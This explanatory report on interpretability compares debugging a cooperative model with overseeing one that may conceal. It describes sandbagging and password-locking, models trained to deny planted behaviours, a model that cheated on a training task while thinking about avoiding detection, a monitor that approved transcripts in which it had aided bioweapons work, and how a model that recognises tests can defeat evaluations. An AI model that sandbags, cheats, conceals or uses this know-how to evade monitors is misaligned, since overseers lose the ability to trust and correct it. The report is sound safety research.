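# Interpretability for debugging a cooperative model and for overseeing one that may conceal

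## Two users of interpretability and what each assumes about the model

Interpretability is the study of how an AI model reaches its outputs. Most current models are neural networks. Training adjusts a network's weights, a huge set of numbers, until the network does its task well. When the network handles an input, it computes more long lists of numbers, called activations, before it produces an answer. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design only the training process and in almost all cases do not understand the mechanism it produces. Interpretability tools recover parts of that mechanism, or at least clues to it.

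Interpretability has two kinds of users, who may use the same tool. An operator builds or runs a model and wants to find and fix its accidental errors. The operator makes a cooperative assumption that nothing in the model works to mislead whoever inspects it. An overseer has to judge whether a model deserves trust, and makes an adversarial assumption that the model, or whoever trained it, may be working to mislead the inspector.

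A version of this distinction first applied to people. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) separated settings where everyone shares a goal, with model debugging as the typical case, from settings where interests conflict, such as when a bank has to explain a loan refusal to an applicant who may contest it as discriminatory. The bank chooses the explanation and has no incentive to choose one that helps the applicant. The software in this example has no interests of its own, but work on language models adds the possibility that the model itself is concealing something.

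### An engineer with an X-ray classifier

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) begins with an engineer who trains networks to detect arthritis in knee X-rays. She receives a finished model, a standard image-recognition network, that a hospital is about to use. She does not know that the model relies on a hospital tag that appears in the images. The tag is a spurious signal, meaning an input feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task. Recognizing that such a signal is spurious takes medical knowledge, because statistically the tag does predict the label.

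"Relies on" is defined here by an exact test. Adebayo and colleagues paste the tag into images that lack it and that the model does not already assign to the class the tag goes with, then count how often the model switches to that class. They call a model spurious if it switches more than 85% of the time, and normal if it switches less than 10% of the time for every class and every signal they tried. The engineer cannot run this test, because she would first have to think of pasting in a tag. She is asking the much wider question of whether anything is wrong with the model and, if so, what.

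The person debugging the classifier can assume that it does not resist inspection. If she misses the fault, the hospital gets a device that relies on labels in the images instead of the knees, and it will make mistakes on patients whose images have a different label or none. A false alarm would lead her to discard or retrain a sound model.

Adebayo and colleagues measure the two errors separately. To measure misses, they compare a tool's explanations for a faulty model and a normal one on ordinary, untagged images. If the explanations look alike, they give the engineer no reason to suspect a fault. To measure false alarms, they make the same comparison on tagged images, where a close match means that the tool will make a model that ignores the tag look faulty. The engineer succeeds if she diagnoses the fault correctly, declining to recommend the model and naming the tag as the reason. She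 can then confirm the diagnosis by removing the tag and running the model again.

### An evaluator with a language model that may be holding back

AI developers and government institutes test language models for dangerous capabilities, and the scores help decide which safeguards a model needs. A low score is reassuring only if it reflects what the model can do. A model is sandbagging when it performs below its true ability on such a test. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an evaluator who sees a mediocre score on, say, a hacking exercise and has to work out whether the model is unable to do the exercise or is performing below its ability.

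The evaluator is an overseer and cannot assume that the model is honest, so it cannot rely on the model's own answers. If the evaluator misses a dangerous ability, the developer releases the model with fewer safeguards than it needs, and neither its users nor outside parties know. A false alarm is disruptive too. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) discuss responses such as a deeper investigation or a pause in deployment, and argue that a developer needs evidence that a detector works before taking such steps based on its results.

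That is why Taylor and colleagues set a three-part standard for success. The investigators had to assign at least 90% credence to sandbagging for every model that was sandbagging, and no more than 50% for every model that was not. They also had to back each accusation with evidence that a referee rated at least four out of seven for legibility. Even a correct hunch does not count without that evidence, whereas the engineer with the X-ray classifier can act on a hunch because she can check it herself in an afternoon.

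The evaluator can also use elicitation, which means recovering the model's full ability through prompting or further training, whatever caused the low score. Elicitation can make the test result usable without settling whether the model was holding back. Detection is harder because it must also correctly identify models that were not holding back.

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition, stated or not, that someone is testing it, complicates all of this. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a simulated scenario in which a model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down, and also learns something it could use to blackmail him. If the model behaves well because it thinks the scenario is a test, its good behaviour is weak evidence of how it would behave in real use. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente,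 Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) calls the awareness unverbalised when the model believes it is in a test but does not say so, which means that reading the transcript will not reveal the belief.

### Accidental faults, planted flaws and concealment

The hospital tag is an accidental fault, which the model learned from its training data without anyone intending it. A planted flaw is one that a developer trained in on purpose, such as a hidden trigger that switches on bad behaviour. The overseer then faces a human adversary, much like the loan applicant facing the bank, and the model need not have any aim of its own. When the model itself conceals something, it acts to create a false belief in its inspectors because that belief serves one of its goals.

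A suspiciously weak test score does not show whether a model has a bug or is concealing what it can do. Taylor and colleagues point out that hidden underperformance could come from a clumsy attempt to remove a dangerous skill that only suppresses it, from a malicious developer who wants to beat the tests, or from a model that underperforms strategically.

Nearly all the experimental evidence about concealment comes from flaws that researchers planted in models. To find out whether a tool works, they need cases where they already know the answer, and they would fail to identify a model that deceives well. *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, a 2023 research agenda from Anthropic, therefore proposed starting with models that are deceptive by design. A model organism is a model that researchers deliberately give a known flaw so they can study it and test detection methods on it. In the talk *Alignment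 Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, Evan Hubinger compared this to mouse studies, in which a laboratory creates the disease it wants to understand.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes how to build a model that conceals a planted behaviour. The researchers first train a model either on 6,000 conversations, half of which display the behaviour, or on 40,000 invented documents reporting that the model behaves this way. These models often admit to the behaviour when asked, so the researchers collect the admissions, have another model rewrite them into replies that don't reveal it, and train on the rewritten versions.

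Sandbagging requires a different training method, called password-locking. Researchers train a model to perform badly unless its input contains a certain string. They can then use the password to measure the model's real ability, which proves that the skill is hidden and not missing. Taylor and colleagues required a gap of at least ten percentage points between performance with and without the password.

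In an auditing game, a red team prepares a model with a planted flaw, and a blue team that doesn't know the flaw has to find it with whatever tools the rules allow. Some games include models with no planted flaw, so a blue team that suspects every model loses.

The argument for using planted flaws as stand-ins for real ones is that both are hard to find for the same reason. In an interview with Daniel Filan, the MIT researcher Stephen Casper made this point about Trojans, which are weaknesses that an attacker implants in a model. A model with a Trojan and a deceptively aligned model both behave normally until some trigger appears, and ordinary testing is unlikely to hit the trigger.

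Smith and colleagues are more doubtful, and they borrow a scale of deception from the study of animals. A stick insect deceives with its body, an opossum plays dead by reflex, and a poker player bluffs because of what the bluff will make an opponent believe. Overseers worry only about the poker player's kind of deception. A model trained to answer wrongly whenever the user is named Alice is probably acting by reflex, like the opossum. A detector that catches this model may have learnt to spot a reflex, and nobody yet knows whether it would also detect deception like the poker player's.

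Prompting a model to deceive does not solve the problem. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes an early sandbagging demonstration in which experimenters instructed the model to give wrong answers to dangerous questions. In another, the model's instructions included the information that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. The second is closer to strategic behaviour, but the experimenters still supplied the goal and the reason to underperform.

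In a few cases, the flaw was not planted. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, and that its activations pointed to thoughts about avoiding detection. But the evidence of motive came from an interpretability tool, so the case is not an independent test of such tools. Planted flaws are not always easier to detect than natural ones. Taylor and colleagues warn that models trained directly to sandbag may be harder to catch than accidental sandbaggers, because they never need to reason in writing about holding back. A tool's record on model organisms can therefore overstate or understate how well it would detect flaws that were not planted.

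### How each kind of tool works

Black-box tools use only a model's inputs and outputs, while white-box tools read or change the model's activations or weights. The families of tools below differ mainly in how much the user has to know or guess before starting.

Feature attribution explains only one output of a model for one input, such as the verdict "arthritis" for an image. The simplest method computes a gradient, which measures how much the score for arthritis would change if each pixel changed slightly. SmoothGrad averages this gradient over several noisy copies of the image. LIME and SHAP don't need access to the inside of the model. They vary the input and use the changes in the output to estimate how much each part contributed. These methods produce a score for every pixel, word or table column, often drawn as a heat map.

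Concept tests check only for concepts that the user thinks to test. With TCAV, the best-known method, the user collects images that show a concept, such as a hospital tag, and random images that do not. The method finds a direction in the model's activations that separates the two groups. It then reports the share of images in a given class for which a small push in that direction would raise the class score.

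Training-data attribution traces a prediction back to the training examples that influenced it. Influence functions, the usual method, estimate without retraining how the model's error on one test case would change if a particular training example had counted slightly more. The user gets a list of training examples ranked by influence. If the top twenty X-rays all carry the same tag, the user has reason to check whether the model relies on that tag.

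A linear probe is a simple classifier on a model's activations. The user runs the model on texts labelled, for example, as honest or deceptive, records the activations, and fits a weighted sum that separates the two groups. The probe then gives any new text a score. The method depends on these labels, which Smith and colleagues find are missing for strategic deception. A probe also detects correlation, as Sharkey and colleagues stress, so a high score may reflect something that merely accompanied deception in the examples.

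A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained without labels to rewrite each of the model's activations as a sum of a few components from a large dictionary. Training rewards it for rebuilding the original activation accurately. Afterwards, a person or a language model looks at the texts on which each component is most active and names it according to their interpretation. The user sees a short list of named components for each word of a transcript. The logit lens is a related but cruder method that translates activations from the middle of the network directly into the words the model would rank as most likely at that point.

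Steering vectors change a model's activations instead of just reading them. Sheshadri and colleagues build one for honesty by running the model on matched honest and dishonest responses and taking the difference in activations. They then add this vector to the model's activations while it answers a question. The auditor compares the steered answer with the normal one and looks for anything the steering revealed.

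Activation verbalisers are language models that put another model's activations into words. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes them as a growing family that includes activation oracles and natural language autoencoders. An activation oracle takes activations and a question and returns an answer. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues make one by training a copy of the model on about a million examples with known answers: questions about the instructions the model was following, yes-or-no questions about a text, and guesses at the words just before or after. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), researchers ask the oracle whether a model believes it is in evaluation or in deployment, present the two options in both orders, and compare how strongly the oracle leans towards each word.

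A natural language autoencoder does not need questions or known answers. One language model turns an activation into a paragraph of text, and another tries to rebuild the activation from that paragraph alone. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes this as replacing a sparse autoencoder's learned dictionary with ordinary English. Training rewards both models when the rebuilt activation closely matches the original. The reward does not require the paragraph to be true, or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues keep it readable by first training both models on summaries that Claude wrote, then penalising drift during later training.

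Black-box prompting needs only text. An auditor can converse with the model normally, or write the opening words of its reply and let it continue, which is known as prefilling. The auditor can also have the model write the user's next message, or remove the chat format and have it continue raw text. Auditors hope that the model's training to keep quiet as an assistant does not carry over to these formats. Sheshadri and colleagues also build scaffolded versions, in which a helper model writes a varied batch of prompts, runs them on the target model and gives the auditor every reply.

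## Theoretical arguments on whether debugging tools survive concealment

A wrong heat map or list of named components looks much like a right one. An engineer who suspects that her tool is wrong can change the model and see what happens. Someone who has to rely on the explanation itself is in a weaker position. Bordt and colleagues argue that the provider's honesty alone would not fix this, because a complicated model usually has no single correct explanation.

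### Why the bank can choose its explanation

The argument concerns post-hoc explanations, which a separate algorithm produces after the model has made its decision. Say a bank's model refuses Mr Smith a loan. LIME or SHAP would report how much his income, age and other details contributed. A counterfactual explanation would give a change that would have reversed the decision, such as an income 10,000 euros higher. Mr Smith wants the true reason so that he can contest the refusal or do better next time.

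Bordt and colleagues give two reasons for thinking that he cannot get it. The first is that the algorithm has only the information in its data. If a medical model predicts a disease from age and blood pressure, an explanation may point to age when the real cause is smoking, which nobody recorded. This can happen even when everyone is cooperating. The second reason is mathematical, because there is no unique way to divide the credit for a decision among the inputs of a complicated function. LIME looks at how the output changes close to Mr Smith's case, while SHAP compares him with a reference population, and both are reasonable interpretations of what "contributed" means. A sanity check can rule out a method that ignores the model, but it cannot settle which of two reasonable methods is more correct.

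The bank therefore has four things to choose, and Bordt and colleagues show on small datasets how much each can matter.

The party providing an explanation can choose the algorithm that produces it. In one comparison, four algorithms explained the same model's prediction of whether a person earned more than $50,000, based on that person's census record. SHAP gave a large weight to age, while DiCE, a counterfactual method, ranked capital gains highest.

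It can set the algorithm's parameters. LIME's scores depend on how widely it varies the input and how many variations it tries, and a counterfactual method's results depend on how it measures closeness. Even with one counterfactual method, there were more than 100 different explanations to choose from for each applicant in a German credit dataset with 20 features.

It can choose the model, and with it the decision boundary between acceptance and refusal. Two models can agree on nearly every case and still have different boundaries. On a diabetes dataset, a linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions, yet their SHAP explanations could differ for a patient who received the same prediction from both.

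It can also choose the reference dataset that SHAP compares the applicant with. In a toy example with two population groups, switching the reference from one group to the whole population moved almost all the attribution from one feature to the other.

The bank can do all of this without cheating. Each choice is defensible on its own, so a judge or regulator has little to object to. Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner who can query the model should ignore the bank's explanations and test the decisions herself, for example by comparing refusal rates between groups on data she has picked. They don't object to using explanations for debugging, where having many to look through can help.

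### When the overseer chooses the tool

The overseer of a language model is better placed than Mr Smith because she makes three of the bank's four choices herself. She picks the algorithm, sets its parameters and assembles the reference data. The model, or whoever trained it, still determines the decision boundary, and the exact shape of the function she is inspecting affects any tool's output.

In another experiment, Bordt and colleagues trained a classifier on breast cancer data, where it reached 96% accuracy, and then trained the same kind of classifier on random labels. The SHAP explanations of the two were hard to tell apart, even though no one had tried to fool SHAP. If a model that has learnt the task and one trained on random labels can produce similar explanations, a concealing model and an honest one might too.

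The overseer also has less control over the reference data than it seems. A linear probe's reference data are its labelled examples, and Smith and colleagues found that reliable labelled examples are missing for strategic deception.

Even when a model has no motive to mislead, several explanations can fit the same evidence, and white-box tools share this problem. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to compute XOR, a function that returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough to search exhaustively. They found 85 circuits, meaning subsets of the neurons and connections, that computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. Each circuit's neurons could be read as logic gates in an average of about 536 ways that were consistent with the activations,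 giving more than 45,000 possible explanations in total.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting from a candidate algorithm and searching for a place in the network that implements it. They tried two different algorithms, and both passed the causal test perfectly, meaning that changing the relevant activations affected the output as the algorithm predicted. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to about 910,000. Training one network on several functions at once reduced the number. These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may be different, but they think anyone who believes that should demonstrate it.

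Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic view that an explanation doesn't have to be unique, as long as it lets people predict and control the model. That suits an operator. If switching off a circuit stops the error and breaks nothing else, she can accept that another circuit would have explained it equally well. An overseer also wants predictions, but about situations she cannot stage, where explanations that agree on every input she has tried may disagree.

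*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points to an easy precaution against false findings. The title refers to neuroscientists who put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it pictures of people in social situations, and found with the standard analyses of the day that parts of its brain responded. Similarly, feature attribution, probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can all yield plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learnt nothing. The paper recommends testing each finding against an explicit alternative. For example, an overseer could run her tool on a random network, or on a model with no known flaw, to learn how often it gives false positives.

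### What a clean test is worth

The advice to skip the explanations and test the model directly works well for an operator. If an accidental fault appears on 1% of inputs, the chance that 300 independent random tests all miss it is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the fault has about a 95% chance of appearing at least once.

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the general rule that if a fault has frequency ε and the tester accepts a risk η of missing it, ln(1/η)/ε tests are enough. With ε at 1% and η at 5%, that comes to 300 tests. Cutting the risk of a miss to 1% takes 461 tests, and a fault ten times rarer takes about 3,000 at the original 5% risk. An operator can therefore gain more assurance, even about rare faults, by running more tests.

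All of this assumes that the fault is as common in testing as in use. That assumption can fail even when the model conceals nothing. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data contain very little snow, and whose owner lives where it snows all winter. Once somebody thinks of snow, the remedy is to test the car in it.

A model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test is harder to catch, because how often it misbehaves under testing depends on how well it recognises tests. Suppose it misbehaves on 1% of real inputs and recognises nine tests in ten. It then misbehaves in only 0.1% of tests, and the overseer needs about 3,000 tests to be likely to catch it. If it recognises 99 tests in 100, she needs about 30,000. If it recognises every test, it never misbehaves under testing, and no number of tests will catch it. A sound model would produce the same results, so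 they give her no reason to think the model is sound rather than concealing.

Srivastava's proofs cover worst cases, and he notes that they do not show that typical models behave this way. At least in principle, a test still counts fully as evidence if the model cannot distinguish it from real use. The overseer cannot get that evidence by running more tests that the model recognises.

### What an alarm is worth

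A tool that reads a model's internals can be used before the model misbehaves. But as Srivastava points out, its usefulness then depends on its accuracy, and a tool that seems accurate can be nearly useless when what it is meant to detect is rare.

Take a detector that flags 90% of deceptive conversations and, by mistake, 5% of honest ones. Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 is deceptive. Out of 100,000 conversations:

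| | Deceptive | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 4,995 | 5,085 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 94,905 | 94,915 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms, about 1.8%, are correct. In a laboratory test with equal numbers of honest and deceptive conversations, about 95% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. For even half of its alarms to be correct when deception is this rare, its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.09%.

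The overseer learns somewhat more when the detector passes a conversation, because the chance of deception falls from one in 1,000 to about one in 9,500. Whether that is good enough depends on how much harm a single missed case could do.

An operator looking for a rare fault and an overseer looking for rare deception both get mostly false alarms. The operator can quickly check each one herself, as with the hospital tag, but the overseer has no similarly quick way to tell whether a flagged conversation involves deception.

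The overseer could instead ignore individual alarms and use the total to estimate how common deception is. Srivastava's method subtracts the false-alarm rate from the share of conversations flagged, then divides by the difference between the detector's sensitivity and its false-alarm rate. Here that gives (5.085% − 5%) / 0.85 = 0.1%, which is the true figure. But the method needs very exact error rates. If the overseer believed the false-alarm rate was 5% when it was really 5.1%, her estimate would be about 0.22%, more than double the truth. She would have to measure those rates on labelled examples of deception, so the shortage that Smith and colleagues describe undermines this method too.

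### The case for internal access, and the case against relying on it

Black-box testing is weakest when the outputs contain no sign of the problem. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026), by the Deception Team at the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, bases its argument for internal access on this weakness. The team trained a model to use the word "incidentally" whenever it answered a physics question, and to deny having this goal unless it received a password. When a monitor interrogated the model, it gave convincing denials. The example slightly overstates the case for internal access, since anyone who compared the physics answers could have noticed the word. But it does show how little questioning achieves, and a goal that had not yet affected any answer would leave less evidence in the outputs.

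The FAR.AI team argues that strategic deception may be detectable in a model's internals even when its answers hide it. A model can learn to answer "no" to "Are you misaligned?" by reflex. But to deceive only when it will not be caught, or to invent plausible excuses for suspicious behaviour, it probably has to keep track of the truth and of the fact that it is hiding it. If so, that information is somewhere in its activations, and a probe might read it.

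Probes also avoid a problem with using a second language model as the monitor. The second model may be too weak to detect what the first is concealing, or it may be untrustworthy itself, whereas a linear probe has no goals that another model could appeal to. The team built a monitor of this kind that judged the safety of nearly all transcripts accurately but always approved those in which it had itself helped with bioweapons.

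The FAR.AI argument covers only strategic deception. It gives no reason to expect that a reflexive lie would leave an internal trace. Smith and colleagues suspect that many of the flaws planted in model organisms are reflexes, so results on model organisms test the argument only indirectly.

The FAR.AI team lists other weaknesses. A linear probe misses information that the model stores nonlinearly, and it can pick up the wrong feature. White-box methods may generalise worse, because a language model used as a monitor can apply broad knowledge to an unfamiliar case, whereas a probe is trained from scratch. The team considers this question under-explored. Probes have already failed in a real audit. Any tool, black-box or white-box, can also lose its signal when a model has been optimised against it.

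Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, used to believe that it offered a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. He now thinks that people who argue this way hold black-box methods to a standard that interpretability would also fail to meet. Interpretability has serious problems even when a model hides nothing. A concept can be spread over many neurons, sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations with errors, and researchers have no known correct answers to measure their progress against.

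Showing that deception is absent is the hardest task, and it is unclear whether someone would have to understand 90% of a model or 99.99% of it to do so. Nanda is more hopeful about using interpretability to demonstrate that a model is misaligned, but a search that finds no misalignment is only weak evidence that the model is safe. His standard is something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe caused by a system far more intelligent than people, and he doubts that any current line of research will meet it. He is less confident about what would happen if AI systems did the interpretability research themselves.

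Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey mechanistic interpretability for safety at length in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. They hold that standard behavioural measures, such as safety training and searching for harmful outputs, are not robust to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training while keeping other aims. They also find it unclear whether current mechanistic approaches are sufficient for the failures that behavioural measures miss.

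Nanda still wants interpretability as one of several layers of defence. An extra layer helps if its mistakes differ from those of the others. Suppose a second detector, with the same error rates as the one above but unrelated mistakes, checks the 5,085 flagged conversations. It would flag 81 of the 90 deceptive ones and about 250 of the 4,995 honest ones. About 24% of the conversations flagged by both would be deceptive, up from 1.8% with the first detector alone, but the second would miss nine deceptive ones that the first had caught. If both detectors wrongly flag the same honest conversations, the second removes almost no false alarms.

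Nanda would run a probe that takes little compute on everything, and use a slower check when it raises an alarm, such as having another language model read the written reasoning. He also suggests using steering vectors to make a model less aware that it is being tested. He expects interpretability to be good at suggesting explanations for strange behaviour, which people can then verify by other means. This last use is close to ordinary debugging, and an unreliable tool can still serve because a wrong suggestion wastes only the time it takes to check.

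### From a mechanism to an intention

Even if a tool finds a mechanism inside a model that is active whenever the model misleads people, researchers have no agreed method for inferring from it whether the model intends to deceive.

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, illustrates the gap between the two with a program that flips two coins. The first coin determines whether the program trades on insider information, and the second determines whether it admits it. In one run out of four, the program trades and does not admit it. An experimenter who judged only by the outcome would conclude that the program was deceitful in those runs, although nothing in it selects the false report for its effect on anyone.

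With a language model, the inference from a misleading answer to a goal of misleading can fail at several steps. The model may not have favoured the answer, since these models usually choose each word partly at random and can give a false answer even when the truthful one scored higher. Even if the model did favour the false answer, it may not have done so in order to mislead. Shkolnikov proposes comparing a false denial of a real trade, which protects the gains, with a false admission of a trade that never happened, which brings nothing. A model that favours only the false denial is apparently responding to the benefit. Even then, the goal may have come from the prompt or the training data, much as a person can read out a misleading script that somebody else wrote.

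Some of this can be tested by experiment. In guessing games and simulated stock trading with two families of openly available models, Shkolnikov found behaviour that looked deceptive but lacked the mechanism people might have inferred from it. Other interventions gave direct evidence that what the recipient knew affected the model's preference for deceiving. But he does not think that evidence of a deceptive mechanism settles where the goal came from.

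Smith and colleagues trace the difficulty to how people attribute beliefs. Observers can infer an animal's beliefs from its behavior because they have a fair idea of what it wants, such as food, safety or a mate. With a language model, they are unsure of both its beliefs and its wants. A chatbot also does little except talk, so observers can rarely see it act contrary to what it says.

A model's beliefs, if they can be called that, also change with the prompt. When Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a different AI model, they found it very hard to persuade it otherwise. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect, so Gemini may have been sincere when it said it was Qwen. In another scenario, Gemini played a Secret Service agent guarding classified documents who, after a breach, assures the President that they are safe. It described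 its own rigid posture and steady voice, as if it were writing fiction. In the set of prompts that included this scenario, telling the model to stop roleplaying almost always brought back its usual identity. A researcher who labelled both cases as deception could be wrong both times, and a probe trained on those labels would learn the same mistake.

Even with correct labels, a detector that works on one set of deceptions will work on new ones only if they share some internal cause. Smith and colleagues give the example of a chess program, which may often play discovered attacks, in which one piece moves aside to open a line for another, without containing anything that represents a discovered attack, because each one results from the search for a good move. They do not find this exact mechanism very plausible for language models, but it shows that a regular pattern of behaviour need not come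 from a single component. They do not regard detecting deception as hopeless, and they recommend studying models that act as agents, because an agent's actions can contradict what it says.

How much the missing link matters depends on what the user has to decide. Smith and colleagues describe a model that summarises loan applications for a second copy of itself, which then makes the decision. The training data rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, and training also penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model came to describe applicants from the disfavoured countries in more critical language. It may have been planning to conceal its bias, or it may have acquired a reflex to write harshly about some nationalities. An operator can correct the data, retrain the model and measure whether the bias has gone without knowing which explanation is right. An overseer can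 also refuse approval on the basis of the model's behaviour alone, since biased decisions harm applicants whatever their cause. But the difference matters if she has to judge whether the model can be trusted with other work, because a reflex may be confined to loan summaries, while a model that plans to conceal things could do so in any task where it had something to gain.

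## Experiments in which people look for faults with explanation tools

The operator of the biased loan model already knows which bias to remove, but operators usually start with a model that seems to work and don't know whether anything is wrong with it. To test whether explanation tools help at that stage, researchers plant a fault in a model, give people the model and a tool, and record whether they find the fault. Much of this work dates from 2020 to 2024 and uses image classifiers, which are far simpler than today's language models. Those classifiers had no mechanism for hiding the fault, so the experiments measure how hard faults are to find in a cooperative model.

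### Deciding whether a dog classifier is fit to sell

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) studied four kinds of bugs that developers introduce by accident. For the first, they placed every bird in the training images against a sky and every dog against a bamboo forest. The resulting classifier labelled pictures of empty sky "bird" and pictures of empty forest "dog" with 97% accuracy, so it had clearly learnt the backgrounds. For the other three, they flipped the labels on 10% of the training images, replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the top, and gave networks images unlike any in their training data, such as pictures of clothing for a network trained only on handwritten digits.

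They first compared heat maps from 15 feature attribution methods, without human participants. The heat maps showed the background bug clearly, scoring between 0.78 and 0.98 for similarity to a reference map made from the background alone, where 1 means identical. Wrong labels were almost undetectable, because a mislabelled image produced much the same heat map as it did in a model trained with the right label.

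Some methods also failed to reveal the random weights. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that keeps only positive signals as it works back through the network, gave nearly the same heat map after the weights in the upper layers were randomised. With the unfamiliar images, heat maps from the right and the wrong network could look alike to the eye, even though most methods ranked the individual pixels quite differently.

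For the human part of the study, 54 people recruited through a university mailing list played the role of quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. More than 80% reported some experience with machine learning. They saw photographs of dogs, the breed the model predicted for each, and a heat map made with the plain gradient, SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. They rated whether the model was ready to sell, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and explained their rating.

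Participants rated the sound model at a median of 4 with two of the methods and 3 with Integrated Gradients. They rejected the model with a randomised top layer, the model shown unfamiliar breeds, and the model whose training labels were all random (in the earlier comparison, only 10% were). The heat maps had little effect on these rejections, which participants mostly attributed to the visibly wrong predictions.

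The background bug was different because wrong predictions would not reveal it. Each breed had its own background in training, such as blue sky for Chihuahuas, and the researchers tested the model on images with the same backgrounds. Most participants noticed that the heat map did not highlight the part of the image they expected. The median ratings of 2, 2 and 3 leaned towards rejecting the model, but some participants still recommended it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that a method can reveal a spurious signal without leading its users to a reliable decision.

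Everyone in this study saw heat maps, so it cannot show how much the maps helped beyond the predictions alone. Adebayo and colleagues suspect that participants relied on the predictions because they know dogs. An engineer who cannot read X-rays could not judge a model's X-ray predictions this way.

### The hospital tag, the stripe and the blur

Two years later, the X-ray study that opened this report tested whether explanation tools would help someone who did not suspect any spurious signal.

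In the main experiment, a classifier sorted X-rays of children's hands into five stages of bone age. Adebayo and colleagues pasted a tag reading "MGH" onto the training images for one stage, pre-puberty. In other versions, they added vertical stripes or blurred the background instead. They then used the switching test and thresholds described earlier to check that the classifier had learned to rely on the tag, stripes or blur.

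They measured a heat map's usefulness in three ways, each time by scoring how alike two images look. They roughly treated scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high.

The known-signal measure is for a user who already suspects the tag. It compares the faulty model's heat map for a tagged image with an ideal map that highlights only the tag, so a high score is good. The other two measures compare a faulty model with a normal one, as described earlier. The cause-for-concern measure uses ordinary images to capture misses, and the false-alarm measure uses tagged images. A high score is bad on both.

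| Hand X-rays with the tag | Plain gradient | Guided backpropagation | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | 0.65 | 0.81 | High |
| Cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.75 | Low |
| False alarm | 0.51 | 0.68 | Low |

Guided backpropagation was the better method for confirming a suspected tag but the worse one for everything else. This fits the 2020 result, because a method that barely responds to a network's upper layers tends to produce similar pictures for different models.

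The plain gradient's 0.37 is harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the attribution methods would reveal an unknown tag, yet 0.37 on their scale means that the two heat maps look fairly different. Still, the engineer has only one of the two models, so she can't compare their heat maps. The ordinary images also contain no tag for a heat map to point to.

False alarms were a serious problem even for a user who thought of the tag. The researchers also compared the *normal* model's heat maps for tagged images with the ideal map. The plain gradient scored 0.56 for this model and 0.65 for the faulty one, so it highlighted the tag almost as strongly in a model that did not use it.

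The attribution methods failed on blur. On the known-signal measure, the plain gradient scored 0.21 and guided backpropagation 0.13, so an engineer who correctly guessed that the blur mattered would have had little chance of confirming it from a heat map.

TCAV, the concept test, was better at confirming the visible signals and gave few false alarms. It detected the tag and the stripe when the researchers tested for them specifically, but it was less reliable at detecting the blur. When they tested only concepts a radiologist would consider, such as the finger joints and the wrist, the scores did not distinguish the faulty model from the normal one.

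Training-data attribution had a similar limit. It traced tagged test images back to tagged training images, but someone first had to choose a tagged test image. The share of influential training images that came from the correct class was also misleading, because it rose in faulty models and a user could easily take the rise as reassurance.

The researchers also tried ACE, a method that needs no suggestions from the user. It cuts images into segments and treats each segment as a candidate concept. ACE isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples, and it did not work for the stripe or the blur.

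### What a warning added

To see what people would make of these tools, Adebayo and colleagues recruited 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. They told one group about possible spurious signals and told the other group nothing. Participants rated dog-breed classifiers for deployment on the same scale from 1 to 5, with the help of SmoothGrad, TCAV or influence functions, or in a control condition with predictions alone. These were the median ratings:

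| | Not warned, normal model | Not warned, faulty model | Warned, normal model | Warned, faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues report that no method led unwarned participants to reject the faulty model conclusively, and that among warned participants only TCAV did. The explanations still made unwarned participants more doubtful. Their median rating for the faulty model fell from 4 to 3 with each of the three tools, and the researchers mark all three drops as statistically significant. Since 3 is the middle of the scale, it is fair to say that these participants did not conclusively reject the model.

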